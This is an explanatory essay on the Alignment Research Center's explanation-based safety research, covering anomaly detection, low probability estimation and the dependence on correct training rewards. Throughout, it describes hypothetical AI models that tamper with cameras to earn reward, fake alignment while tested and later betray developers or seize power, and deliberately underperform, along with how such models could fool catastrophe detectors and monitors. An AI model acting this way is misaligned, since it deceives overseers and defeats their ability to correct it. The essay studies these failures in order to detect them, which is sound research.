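# Explanation-based AI safety and the training signal it depends on

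## Two ways training can go wrong, and the method that addresses one of them

Developers train a large AI model's behaviour rather than programming it line by line. The model produces an output, some procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. These scores, which may be rewards, labels or losses, make up the training signal.

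Training can go wrong in two ways. The training signal may reward something other than what its designers want, which alignment researchers call outer misalignment. Even if the signal is correct, the model may lack alignment robustness, meaning that it behaves as intended only on inputs that resemble its training data.

Explanation-based AI safety is a set of proposals aimed mostly at the lack of robustness. The plan is to work out from a model's weights why it behaves well in training, and then to detect or predict the cases where that explanation stops holding. Much of the work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. ARC works theoretically. It is unsatisfied with an algorithm if it can see any plausible way the algorithm would eventually break down, so it can rule out most ideas on paper. It concedes that it may therefore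 miss approaches that exploit some helpful structure in real models. Nobody has built a working version of the plan for a frontier model.

### A diamond in a vault

In ARC's standard example, cameras are pointed at a diamond in a vault, and a robber may try to steal it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a setup in which developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks fine whether or not the diamond is still there. To predict such footage correctly, the model may well have to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, but the tampering does not appear on screen, so the people who judge the plan never learn of it.

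*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a forum post about a prize contest for solutions, describes the same vault in a setup closer to ordinary training. An AI operates the traps and other controls, and it learns by trial and error as people reward it for the right behaviour. Those people check cameras that either the robber or the AI may have tampered with. With small changes, this version can show both failures.

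Suppose the developers give the model a reward whenever the diamond is still on camera at the end of the night. Over thousands of simulated burglaries, the model finds two ways to earn it. It can trap the robber, or it can let him leave with the diamond and slide a photograph of one in front of the lens. Both earn the same reward, so if the photograph works more often than the traps, training will favour the photograph. Every number the developers collect will look excellent. This is outer misalignment, in which the model does what the rewards taught it to do, and it will probably keep doing so after deployment.

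Now suppose that someone opens the vault after each training night, tests the stone, and rewards the model only if the real diamond is there. A photograph earns no reward, so the model learns to catch robbers. The developers then deploy it, the nightly inspections stop, and some weeks later the model lets a robber walk out. Every reward was correct, but the rewards did not determine what the model would do in conditions they never covered.

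This can happen in a mundane way, as when every robber in training came through the door and the real one came through the ceiling. The more alarming possibility is deceptive alignment, for which Christiano gave a deliberately odd example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. He imagined a network being trained to predict videos that actually chooses its outputs to bring about as many paperclips as possible. During training it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so it does. After deployment it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion that will lead to more paperclips. A vault model of this kind would guard the diamond for as long as it believed it was being tested. No reward, however accurate, could have separated it from an honest guard during training, because the two behaved identically and earned identical scores.

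On the night of the theft, the two vaults can look the same from outside, with a diamond on the screen and none in the room. But the model with nightly inspections has a long record of actually protecting the diamond, so an investigator could ask what changed. The model rewarded based on footage may have no such record.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

Asking what changed requires some account of how the model worked while it was behaving well. ARC starts from the observation that a diamond staying put on camera is a very specific pattern of predictions across millions of pixels, in which views from different angles agree and the diamond keeps its shape and place from one moment to the next. The account needs to explain why this particular computation, run on these inputs, produces that pattern.

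One answer is that training fitted the model to reality, where diamonds stay put. ARC sets this answer aside. After training, the weights alone determine what the model does with an input, so it should be possible to explain the prediction from the weights and inputs, without mentioning where the weights came from. The explanation would vary from model to model. A simple predictor might treat objects, including the diamond, as basic items with stable properties. A more complex predictor might contain something like a simulation of physics, in which the diamond stays on screen because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

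ARC does not expect anyone to prove, for a complex predictor, that diamonds persist. It wants a heuristic explanation, which is a formal argument, short of proof, that derives the model's behaviour from its weights and inputs. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, illustrates this reasoning with number theory in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview that ARC had published by June 2026. In his example, each whole number up to 2^30 (roughly a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score.

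Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds 600 even cases and 400 odd ones, for a total score of +200. An opinion pollster would divide 200 by 1,000 and estimate the average at 0.2. Heuristic reasoning instead assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. The best guess for every unchecked number therefore stays at zero, so the estimated total stays at 200 and the estimated average is 200 divided by 2^30, or about 0.0000002. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption but not the second. Either kind of assumption can be false in a given problem, and ARC's position is that when one is, some further argument exists that would correct the estimate.

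The pollster's method assumes that the unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. A model that behaves well only under test breaks that assumption, so ARC wants estimates that don't depend on it. One of the best results Winer lists is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron (a simple type of neural network) on random inputs. Averaged over possible settings of the weights, it is more efficient than sampling. A model that guards a vault is a harder case, because training has shaped its weights in great detail and nobody has a formula for its inputs.

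ARC does not require that people be able to read these explanations. It has described its focus as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of neural networks, with formal verification, in which software checks that a program meets its specification. It wants algorithms to find and use the explanations without human involvement. Requiring readability would limit the explanations to what human concepts can express, and the hardest cases are the ones where a model's picture of the world differs from a person's. The drawback is that no person will read the explanation and notice that it includes a photograph held in front of a camera lens.

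A heist illustrates how the algorithm would use an explanation. Suppose light from the diamond and the stability of its atoms explain the steady picture, and a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture does not change, but the explanation no longer covers it, because the continuity now comes from the robber's skill at copying. The explanation also fails if he feeds the cameras a false image, since they no longer pick up light from the diamond. ARC argues that even a replica correct to the last atom would fall outside the explanation. Atoms normally keep their arrangement because it withstands small disturbances, but here someone engineered an enormous disturbance to leave everything looking the same. If a robber did manage to act so that the diamond stayed on camera for the normal reason, it seems plausible to Christiano simply to define that action as not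 stealing the diamond.

Christiano called the general technique mechanistic anomaly detection. It flags an output that looks normal but was produced by a different mechanism from the one that explains a reference set of examples the developers assume to be good. The technique can also be stated more formally, in terms of how a quantity varies over that set. He hoped it would catch the paperclip model too. In training, that model's answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After deployment, they vary because its strategy does. If a detector could distinguish these two causes, developers could shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case.

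He had two reservations. A temporary shutdown might itself cause a catastrophe in some settings, and adequate supervision may be unavailable for some flagged cases. The second reservation concerns the training signal, because retraining on a flagged case requires somebody to know what the right output would have been.

All of this depends on the post's explicit assumption that developers have a collection of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault, always because it really does. They could assemble such a collection by inspecting the vault every night, but with only the cameras they could not be sure of having one.

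### How ARC came to separate the two problems

The 2021 report did not divide the work in this way. It named one problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is the problem of getting a model to report what it believes and not what a human evaluator would conclude. ARC located the core difficulty in learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. An honest report about the vault would be useful against either failure. It could correct the reward on a night when the model had fooled the cameras, and it could raise the alarm when a model that had been reliable in training stopped guarding the stone. As long as one tool seemed able to do both jobs there was little reason to keep the jobs apart. (Simply training a model to give honest answers may teach it to give the answers people would believe, which is what makes ELK hard.)

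In a November 2022 post, Christiano proposed anomaly detection as a strategy for ELK, with deceptive alignment as a further application. By October 2024, ARC had separated the problems more explicitly. It placed most of its research under two subproblems, alignment robustness and ELK, and hoped that heuristic explanations would help with both. It treated outer alignment, which means getting the training signal right, as a separate problem. ELK might help with outer alignment by giving the reward function access to relevant information that the model already had. Explanations could therefore help with robustness directly, but they could improve the training signal only by first helping to solve ELK.

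Winer's overview, which gives his own view rather than ARC's, lists five ingredients that ARC's plan needs. The fourth, "Something to align to", is the training signal. It is a mathematically well-defined function, possibly slow and impractical, that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, for goodness. The plan needs this function to define what to estimate, because the rest of the plan would estimate how often a model does something catastrophic and then train the model to lower that estimate.

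Winer acknowledges that little of this exists. He writes that ARC has spent very little time on the question recently and that he considers it the most neglected part of the agenda. The version he finds most plausible is an AI that helps its user stay safe and learn about the world according to the user's current preferences, and leaves the hard questions to the user's later judgement. This version faces the vault problem, because an AI that answers to a user's eventual judgement can do well either by improving the world or by influencing the user. Winer considers telling the two apart a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to handle.

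He also suggests that anomaly detection might help by distinguishing a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because of hacked cameras. That would be valuable, but it would not remove the dependence, because the detector Christiano proposed in 2022 can tell the two apart only if someone has already supplied a set of examples with no hacked cameras. Winer marks the detector as optional, says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and reports that ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on why models achieve low loss at all.

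Christiano returned to lead ARC as executive director in 2026, after two years in the US government's AI safety institute and its successor. ARC's staff page lists him among five full-time researchers. He earlier ran alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. He has now also joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In October 2026 he put ARC's chance of success closer to 10 percent than to 50, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

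Christiano does not think that work on the training signal alone will be enough either. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, he expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Other researchers are trying to supply better rewards for stronger models in other ways, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. These efforts are mostly separate from ARC's, and the case for combining them depends on what ARC's work could achieve without theirs.

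If the rewards were wrong, an explanation of the rewarded behaviour does not show that the behaviour was what the developers wanted. In the vault where the model earned its rewards from footage, suppose ARC gets everything it hopes for, including a complete and accurate explanation of how the model keeps a diamond on the screen. That explanation includes the photograph in front of the lens. If the developers use those rewarded nights as their reference set, a detector built on them will not flag the model for putting the photograph in place, and it may well flag the one night when the model catches the thief.

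## Where explanation-based methods take in a judgement of good and bad

A detector that treats the photograph nights as normal is working as Christiano designed it. Its standard of normal comes from the reference set, which somebody has to choose. ARC's other proposals also need an outside judgement, but they get it from a program that recognises catastrophes, a slow model that people trust, or a function that scores outcomes.

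### Anomalies relative to a reference set

Christiano's November 2022 post for ARC states the anomaly detection task formally. It starts with a function f, which combines the AI model with some numerical property of its output, and a reference set D, on which f varies around an average E[f]. Given a new input x∗, the detector must determine how much of the difference f(x∗) − E[f] comes from the causes that normally make f vary on D, and the rest is the anomaly.

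Suppose f is the brightness of the diamond in the model's predicted footage. On D it averages 100, and it varies because the vault's lamps flicker. On a new night f is 120. If the lamps are bright enough to add 20, the detector flags nothing. If they would add only 5, something else has added the other 15, perhaps the glossy paper of a photograph, and the detector flags the night. An ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs, but this one looks for unusual handling of an input, so it could pass a very strange night and flag one that looks ordinary.

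No step of this calculation requires a judgement of good or bad. In one exercise Christiano proposed, a language model writes a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may lack the answer, or it may have the answer but represent the character as not knowing it. If the model lacked the answer in every reference case, a successful detector should flag the cases where it has the answer. A developer who used this detector as a safety alarm would therefore get an alert whenever the model portrayed the character competently.

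The developers must therefore supply a D in which every example is good, and good for the right reason. They can arrange this in a laboratory test. Christiano suggested training f to do a task on a clean dataset while also training it to output large numbers on a second, "backdoor" dataset. The detector is then given an input with a large output and has to determine whether the backdoor caused it. The experimenters know which examples are clean because they planted the backdoor themselves. In the vault example, knowing which examples are clean would require the nightly inspections.

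D also has to be varied. If every robber in D used the same kind of drill, an honest defence against a new kind might count as an anomaly. ARC's researchers accept that some harmless novelties would cause false alarms, though they have disagreed about how outlandish an event would need to be to cause one.

### Catastrophes too rare to sample

Low probability estimation requires a definition of bad behaviour, though not a set of good examples. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) sets up the problem with an input distribution, a model and a specification of the catastrophe. The task is to estimate how often the model's behaviour meets that specification when this happens too rarely to find by testing. A billion test runs may well reveal nothing if the catastrophe happens less than once in a billion runs. Hilton cares about such tiny probabilities because they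 can become much larger when conditions change.

Hilton's example is a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032, and behaves well until it is. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect that other details don't fit. He suggests randomising those details, such as the president's name, so that a few of the articles would pass the model's check, even though the tester can't tell which ones. An estimator with access to the model's internals might then find three neurons that each check one detail, and that the model behaves badly if all three fire. Developers could select against that structure without producing an article that passes the check.

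The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how this would fit into training. Developers build a catastrophe detector, C, which examines the output of a model, M, and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. C might be a group of GPT-5 instances that investigate at length whether M has done anything suspicious, so it could be far too slow to run on every output after deployment. The developers join M and C into a single function and estimate its average value, which is the probability that C returns 1. They search for input distributions that raise this probability and train M to lower it.

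Suppose, for example, that C returns 1 only if an output meets three conditions, each of which holds once in a million times. If an explanation of M and C shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6, or 10^-18. Finding this by running the combined system would take roughly 10^18 samples, or some 30,000 years at a million runs per second. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each one separately with about a million samples, which takes three seconds in total at the same speed.

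The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A model that deliberately met all three at once would have this effect, so the explanation has to be able to detect such coordination.

Even a perfect estimate gives only the probability that C returns 1. Suppose C checks the vault's camera footage and returns 1 if the diamond leaves the screen. For the model that holds up photographs, the estimator could correctly put that probability near zero even if the diamond disappeared every week. Hilton says in his talk that defining the catastrophe would remain an issue even after someone solved the formal estimation problem.

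ARC suggests returning to anomaly detection when M is clever enough to fool the detector C. Developers would first make C robust enough that M could fool it only by deliberately working out how. They would then explain why C usually returns 0 on the training distribution, and use the explanation to build a second detector, A, which returns 1 when C has returned 0 for an unusual reason. Training would minimise the average of max{C(M(x)), A(x)}, so M would receive the same penalty whichever detector fired. A photograph would be penalised as heavily as a visible theft, unless photographs were already the usual reason for C's zeros. Developers could therefore accept a C that M is able to fool, provided that M had not been fooling it on the examples they set out to explain.

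### Estimates that improve with an argument

All of this requires an algorithm, G, that can turn an explanation into a number. ARC writes G(X | π) for the algorithm's best estimate of a quantity X given an argument π about X.

A small circuit from *Competing with sampling* shows how π can improve an estimate. The circuit takes three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and computes (x1 and x2) and (x2 and x3). X is the fraction of the time that it returns 1. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so an estimator that treats the brackets as independent multiplies 1/4 by 1/4 and gets 1/16. But x2 appears in both brackets, and the circuit returns 1 only when all three inputs are 1, which happens 1/8 of the time. If π contains the fact that the brackets share an input, G can correct its estimate to 1/8 without running the circuit.

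Other facts have no explanation of this kind. A circuit with 100 inputs might ignore all but the first ten and happen to return 1 on 49 percent of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten. An argument can establish that the other 90 inputs don't matter. But the 49 percent is an accident, so the estimator has to try the settings to find it. If it has time for only half of them, it should try those and assume that the circuit returns 1 on half of the rest.

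By 2026 ARC had added this distinction to its notation by giving the estimator a compute budget, m, so that G(X | π) became G_m(X | π). The argument π describes the structure that training has put into a network, and the estimator uses the budget to work out details that have no explanation. ARC had earlier imagined constructing arguments for particular behaviours, but it had no good way to decide which of a model's many features deserved one. It now hopes for a single π per model, about as long as the list of the model's weights, that helps answer typical questions about the model. A very specific question may need some additional advice.

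ARC judges an estimator by comparing it with sampling. Averaging a model's outputs on N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, for every network, some reasonably short π lets a mechanistic estimator match or beat that error in about the time those N runs would take. The conjecture covers the average error over many randomly chosen questions, because for a single question π could contain the answer. It isn't fully formal, since ARC has no definition of "mechanistic" beyond a rough rule that the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure and not generalise from samples.

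Developers could make little use of a good π if they couldn't find it. A stronger version of the principle therefore adds an explaining algorithm, which monitors a training run and builds π in about the same time as the training takes. This would roughly double the compute needed, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding catastrophe. The principle only requires the estimator to match sampling in general, but ARC expects trained networks to have enough structure for a good estimator to do far better.

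The most mathematical part of the programme contains no judgement of good and bad. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the conjecture would apply equally to the rate at which one chess network beats another. When someone asked Hilton about rare events that people would welcome, such as finding a winning lottery ticket, he replied that the methods depended relatively little on which kind of event they estimated.

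### Borrowing the judgement of a slower model

Developers may sometimes have a model, T, whose answers they trust but which is too slow to use, for example because it reasons at great length before it answers. They train a faster model, U, to do the same tasks, but worry that U gives good answers only while it believes it is in training. Safe distillation would check whether U's answer differs from the one T would have given, without running T and in about the time U takes to respond.

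ARC has often worked with this case because any disagreement with T counts as an anomaly, so nobody has to decide whether a new drill is different enough to count. The check may also be possible, since U learned to solve the same problems as T and may already contain the information needed to predict T's answer.

One former ARC researcher doubts that having T would help much, and gives an example from chess. Suppose U is a neural network that plays well and T is the minimax algorithm, which finds the best move by working through every possible continuation and would take exponential time. U and T will often choose the same move. Detecting when U is losing on purpose requires some explanation of why they normally agree. The obvious approach is to match parts of U's computation with parts of T's, but a network's activations are unlikely to contain anything corresponding to pieces of that enormous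 search. More realistic pairs have a similar problem, because T might write pages of reasoning or search the web while U answers in a single pass.

The objection is persuasive against any plan to match the two computations. ARC's sampling conjecture suggests another approach, in which an estimator would calculate U's chance of winning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of U's strategy. A deliberate blunder would then lower the estimate without anyone having to find T's search inside U. But Wu and colleagues themselves call the conjecture bold, and ARC cannot yet explain networks much simpler than one that plays chess.

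The chess example also makes T look better than it usually would. Minimax cannot be wrong about the best move, because the rules settle who has won. In the vault example, T might be a slow model that studies the footage for an hour before judging it. If the photograph still fools T, U can keep holding up photographs without ever disagreeing with T.

### Training against the estimate

Winer's overview for ARC describes a full training pipeline built around the estimator. As a model trains, a monitoring process would detect new structure in the weights and convert it into advice for the estimator. The estimator would combine this advice with a description of the inputs the model is likely to receive, and calculate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure. The developers would then optimise the model to reduce that quantity.

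Monitoring has to happen during training because inspecting the finished weights may not reveal enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, no inspection of them would reveal a hidden plan. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording each piece of structure as training creates it.

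The description of the inputs also has to be accurate, but that is a question of fact. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, so Winer would learn this from data. He is willing to trust samples here because nothing has optimised the public's questions to look reassuring, whereas training has optimised the model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

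The judgement of good and bad enters through the scoring function, Winer's "Something to align to". The function can be slow, because the estimator would analyse it and would not have to run it on every output, but it needs an exact definition. "Whatever the vault's inspectors would say" is not exact until somebody writes down a computation that stands in for the inspectors. A neural network with fixed weights is exactly defined, but it can still score outputs wrongly, for example by giving full marks to camera footage of a photograph of a diamond.

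An error in the scoring function does more harm here than it would in a method that only measures. If developers only estimated how often the diamond left the screen, a wrong function would give them false confidence in a model trained some other way. In Winer's pipeline they train the model to lower the estimate, so they also teach it bad behaviour that the function fails to penalise. Wu and colleagues hope that such training could remove dangerous behaviour that never appeared in a sample. But if the function scores only footage, the same training would make the model more reliable at fooling the camera with photographs, including on kinds of night that ordinary training would never have covered.

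### What ARC has achieved so far

Wu and colleagues describe the multilayer perceptron algorithm that Winer lists among ARC's best results. It works on untrained networks with random weights and on inputs drawn from a bell curve. It tracks statistics called cumulants, which include the mean of each neuron's activity, the covariances between neurons, and higher-order terms that measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs, approximates how each layer changes them, and reads off the mean at the end, without running the network on any input.

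The team proves that, for networks of fixed depth, the best version of the algorithm becomes faster than sampling as the networks get wider. To reach a squared error on the order of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², where n is the number of neurons per layer. The algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so at a width of 1,000 it would be about 1,000 times faster, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that the required error is small enough and that each neuron applies a polynomial to its input. Practical networks mostly use other functions, but the team believes the proof would extend to them.

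The experiments used one of those more common functions, with 256 neurons per layer. For the same amount of computation, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code does less well in running time, because it spends most of its time on steps that make up a small share of the operations.

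The team also tested the algorithm on rare events by asking how often an output would exceed a threshold. With as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, it kept its relative error below 30 percent for events with a probability of roughly one in 570,000, about 100 times too rare for those samples to reveal. This is the best evidence that explanations can be used for low probability estimation, though the networks tested had no learned structure to explain.

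The team also tried training against an estimate on a small scale, using its estimates to train a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One likely reason is that the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, and the weights stop being random as soon as the network starts to learn.

ARC has made much less progress on trained networks. Hilton described experiments on language models with one to four layers and about a million parameters. A "catastrophe" occurred when the model's top choice for the next word was a particular word, such as "tree", that had been selected at random. The best methods were sophisticated forms of sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the word. ARC's method, which used the model's internals, came second, ahead of naive sampling. It drew only on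 the last hidden layer, so it was a weak test of what a full explanation might achieve.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to far smaller networks. Its *AlgZoo* collection contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, according to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton proposed a practical test of understanding for such networks, which is to estimate a network's loss without samples at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. He reported that this can be surprisingly hard even for networks this small. Frontier models have billions of times as many parameters as the 32-parameter network.

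Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying learned structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Anomaly detection is even less well understood. He says he cannot begin to articulate how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can explain it, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible.

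The experiments have not needed anyone to judge whether an outcome was bad, because they used a threshold or an arbitrary word in place of a catastrophe. Nobody can be mistaken about whether a model's top choice was "tree". A system for protecting diamonds, or anything else people care about, would need a source for that judgement.

| Method | Judgement that must already be correct | Who is expected to supply it |
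|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | A reference set in which every example is good for the right reason | The developers, who would have to verify the examples; the 2022 proposal assumes that they have done so |
| Low probability estimation | A detector that recognises catastrophes | A slow group of AI models that the developers assemble to investigate outputs |
| Safe distillation | A slow model that gives the right answers | A model the developers already trust, given much more time to think |
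| Winer's training pipeline | A well-defined function that scores outputs or states of the world | Nobody yet; Winer favours relying on the user's own later judgement for hard questions |

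## How a wrong reward becomes part of the normal explanation

Mark Xu, who worked on anomaly detection at ARC, described to Filan (2023) a simple way to decide what counts as normal. Developers approve every mechanism that was active during training and flag everything else. People inspect whatever is flagged and add it to the approved list if it is harmless. This works only if the AI did nothing bad on the training examples. Xu called such a clean set "something I want to assume", though he was open to arguing about whether the assumption was reasonable.

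Suppose training wrongly rewarded the vault model for holding up photographs. Any accurate explanation of the reference nights then already accounts for the next photograph, so the detector won't flag it. Improving the explanation doesn't help, because a complete explanation covers all the photographs. The detector might flag the next one by luck if the explanation were crude enough to overlook them.

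The harm depends on how often the reward is wrong. It may be wrong throughout, as when it depends only on the footage and the photograph works on most nights. It may be wrong only rarely, as when inspectors test the stone every morning but a skilled forgery fools them once in several thousand episodes. Or it may be right on every episode while the model has a hidden aim it has not yet acted on, as in the paperclip example.

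Even when the reward is wrong throughout, an explanation could help someone who can judge a few cases correctly. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano writes that an explanation must be specific enough to distinguish the case where the model thinks a human face is in front of the camera from the case where it thinks someone will tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture of a face. In his deliberately oversimplified version, a single neuron represents the model's belief that a person is there. With a similar neuron for the diamond, developers could sort the rewarded nights by whether the neuron was on or off. They might then need to open the vault on only a few nights of each kind to find out which kind was good.

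Christiano adds that if no efficient method can separate good actions from bad ones, developers could not train a model to report tampering even with perfect labels.

### What an explanation costs

A large model will have many mechanisms, and an explanation could leave out the rare ones. Whether it leaves out a rare form of tampering depends on how developers measure the quality of an explanation. Hilton proposed a measure in June 2024, in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Surprise accounting counts in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on a side named in advance:

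Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of details it must specify without giving a reason for them. The remaining surprise is how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who has the explanation. An explanation is better when the sum of these two is lower.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks fairly random, yet it returns TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each result is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which returns TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This takes 1 bit to specify, because the gate could have been an AND, and it cuts the remaining surprise to about 106 bits. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the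 circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so one half or the other is always TRUE. This leaves no surprise and takes 23 bits to specify: 1 for the final gate, 15 for the arrangement of the NOT gates, and 7 for the pairs of opposite AND and OR gates.

The same measure shows when to stop looking for a better explanation. If a network has memorised a list of facts and no explanation has a lower total than a lookup table, Hilton considers the lookup table good enough.

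If a reference set contains some tampering, surprise accounting determines when the tampering is worth explaining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diamond appears on camera in 1,000,000 reference episodes. Describing the tampering mechanism takes 2,000 bits. If the explanation leaves it out, each tampered episode adds 10 bits of remaining surprise, about as much as an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Assume that the mechanism, once described, fully accounts for the tampered episodes, including when they happen.

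| Tampered episodes | Share of the reference set | Bits if the explanation leaves tampering out | Bits if it includes tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005% | 500 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 0.02% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 20,000 | 2% | 200,000 | 2,000 |

Above 200 episodes, or 0.02 percent of the set, the better explanation includes the tampering. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the set, so with 100 million episodes it would still be 200, or 0.0002 percent. Collecting more data under the same faulty reward therefore makes the tampering more likely to enter the explanation. Simpler tricks enter after fewer episodes, so a photograph that took only 200 bits to describe would need just 20.

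Hilton suggests searching for the explanation by gradient descent while the model trains, so that it accounts for how training optimised the model, including any backdoors. He also suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Nobody has measured these quantities for a large network, but an explanation that left out rewarded tampering would fall short by Hilton's standard, because the optimisation produced that tampering too.

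ARC's newer plan is to find a single explanation for each model that describes the structure training has added. This could remove the threshold. If a model has learned to tamper, a full description of what it has learned would include the tampering, even if the model rarely did it. A detector would then need another way to tell whether a mechanism is normal.

### Leaving the tampering out

In the appendix to his 2022 post for ARC, Christiano considered how tampering could become part of the normal explanation. Even if a reference set happens to contain no tampering, tampering may have some probability under the distribution the examples came from. The best explanation would therefore include tampering alongside the honest mechanisms. He proposed checking whether the explanation still works with tampering removed.

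Developers choose a small number, ε, that they believe is larger than the share of the reference behaviour due to tampering or any other bad mechanism. They call a subset of the explanation "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the reference set. Given a new input, they look for the plausibly good subset that explains it worst. If that subset fails to explain the input, they treat the input as suspect. They don't have to identify the bad mechanisms, as long as these are rare enough in total.

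Suppose photographs account for 300 of the million episodes, enough for surprise accounting to include them. The developers set ε at 0.05 percent, or 500 episodes. A subset without the photographs explains 999,700 episodes, more than the 999,500 required. That subset cannot explain a new photograph, so the detector flags the photograph. The detector will not flag a trap at the vault door that accounts for 400,000 episodes, because no plausibly good subset can leave the trap out.

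If photographs account for 20,000 episodes, a subset without them explains only 980,000, which is too few. Every plausibly good subset therefore includes photographs, and the detector does not flag the next one. Raising ε to 3 percent would catch photographs again, but it would also let subsets omit any honest mechanism responsible for fewer than 30,000 episodes, so the detector would flag those mechanisms too. Once photographs account for more than half of the episodes, any ε large enough to let subsets omit them also lets subsets omit all the honest guarding, so the detector flags everything.

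The repair can therefore help when the reward is wrong on a small share of episodes, but not when it is wrong throughout. Developers also need to know roughly how small the share is. If they inspect 10,000 randomly chosen episodes and find no tampering, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.03 percent, provided nothing fooled the inspectors. Supporting an ε of one in a billion this way would take around three billion inspections.

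Christiano was optimistic about the approach but listed some limits. The subsets have to resemble a choice of terms from a sum. If developers could draw a subset to include or exclude any individual episode, the test result would be meaningless. Some false alarms would also remain, though he considered them manageable. For example, if ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important kinds of object permanence keep the diamond on screen, a subset can omit any one of them, so the test cannot distinguish that kind from tampering.

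Xu described to Filan a version of the test that uses two sensors, a camera and a scale. Suppose each reports a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would report one a quarter of the time, but they do so half the time because a real diamond triggers both. Separate faults could also trigger both, but in training this might happen only once in a thousand cases. An explanation can leave out that coincidence and still account for 99.9 percent of the variation in the model's behaviour. A new report that depends entirely on the coincidence is suspect.

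A wrong reward would undermine this version too. If the model is rewarded only when both sensors report a diamond, training favours tampering with both at once. If it does so on 5 percent of training nights, an explanation that ignores joint tampering could no longer reach 99.9 percent.

Xu himself asked how developers could know that their clean set was clean. He suggested starting with a randomly initialised model, whose actions are too incoherent to hack every sensor. If a diamond appears on camera while that model is acting, the diamond is probably there. Developers could then ask whether diamonds appear for the same reason under the trained model. Xu found the question complicated and did not claim to have settled it.

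His idea is attractive because it does not rely on the reward being right. But a model with random weights could not stop a robber, and the idea offers no protection if the robber, rather than the model, does the tampering. The model's clean nights would mostly be nights when nobody tried to steal the diamond, so a detector built on them might flag a successful defence as an anomaly.

### A betrayal for the usual reason

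When every reward was right, the reference set contains no rewarded photographs, and the danger is a model that behaves well until its chance to misbehave arrives. Filan gave Xu the example of a model that plans to play nice until day 50 and then take over. Xu supposed that training covers only the first 40 days. An explanation of the model's good behaviour would then have to include that its check for day 50 always returns false. On day 50 the check returns true, and that part of the explanation fails. The detector could flag this without anyone knowing what the model was about to do, though the same rule might flag a harmless model the first time it encountered a new year.

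David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who gave the chess example, is not convinced. He argues that a schemer behaves well in training because that is the best way to gain power at the time, and betrays its developers later because betrayal has become more useful. Both times it does whatever best serves its long-term power, so it betrays them for the "usual reason". ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its agenda.

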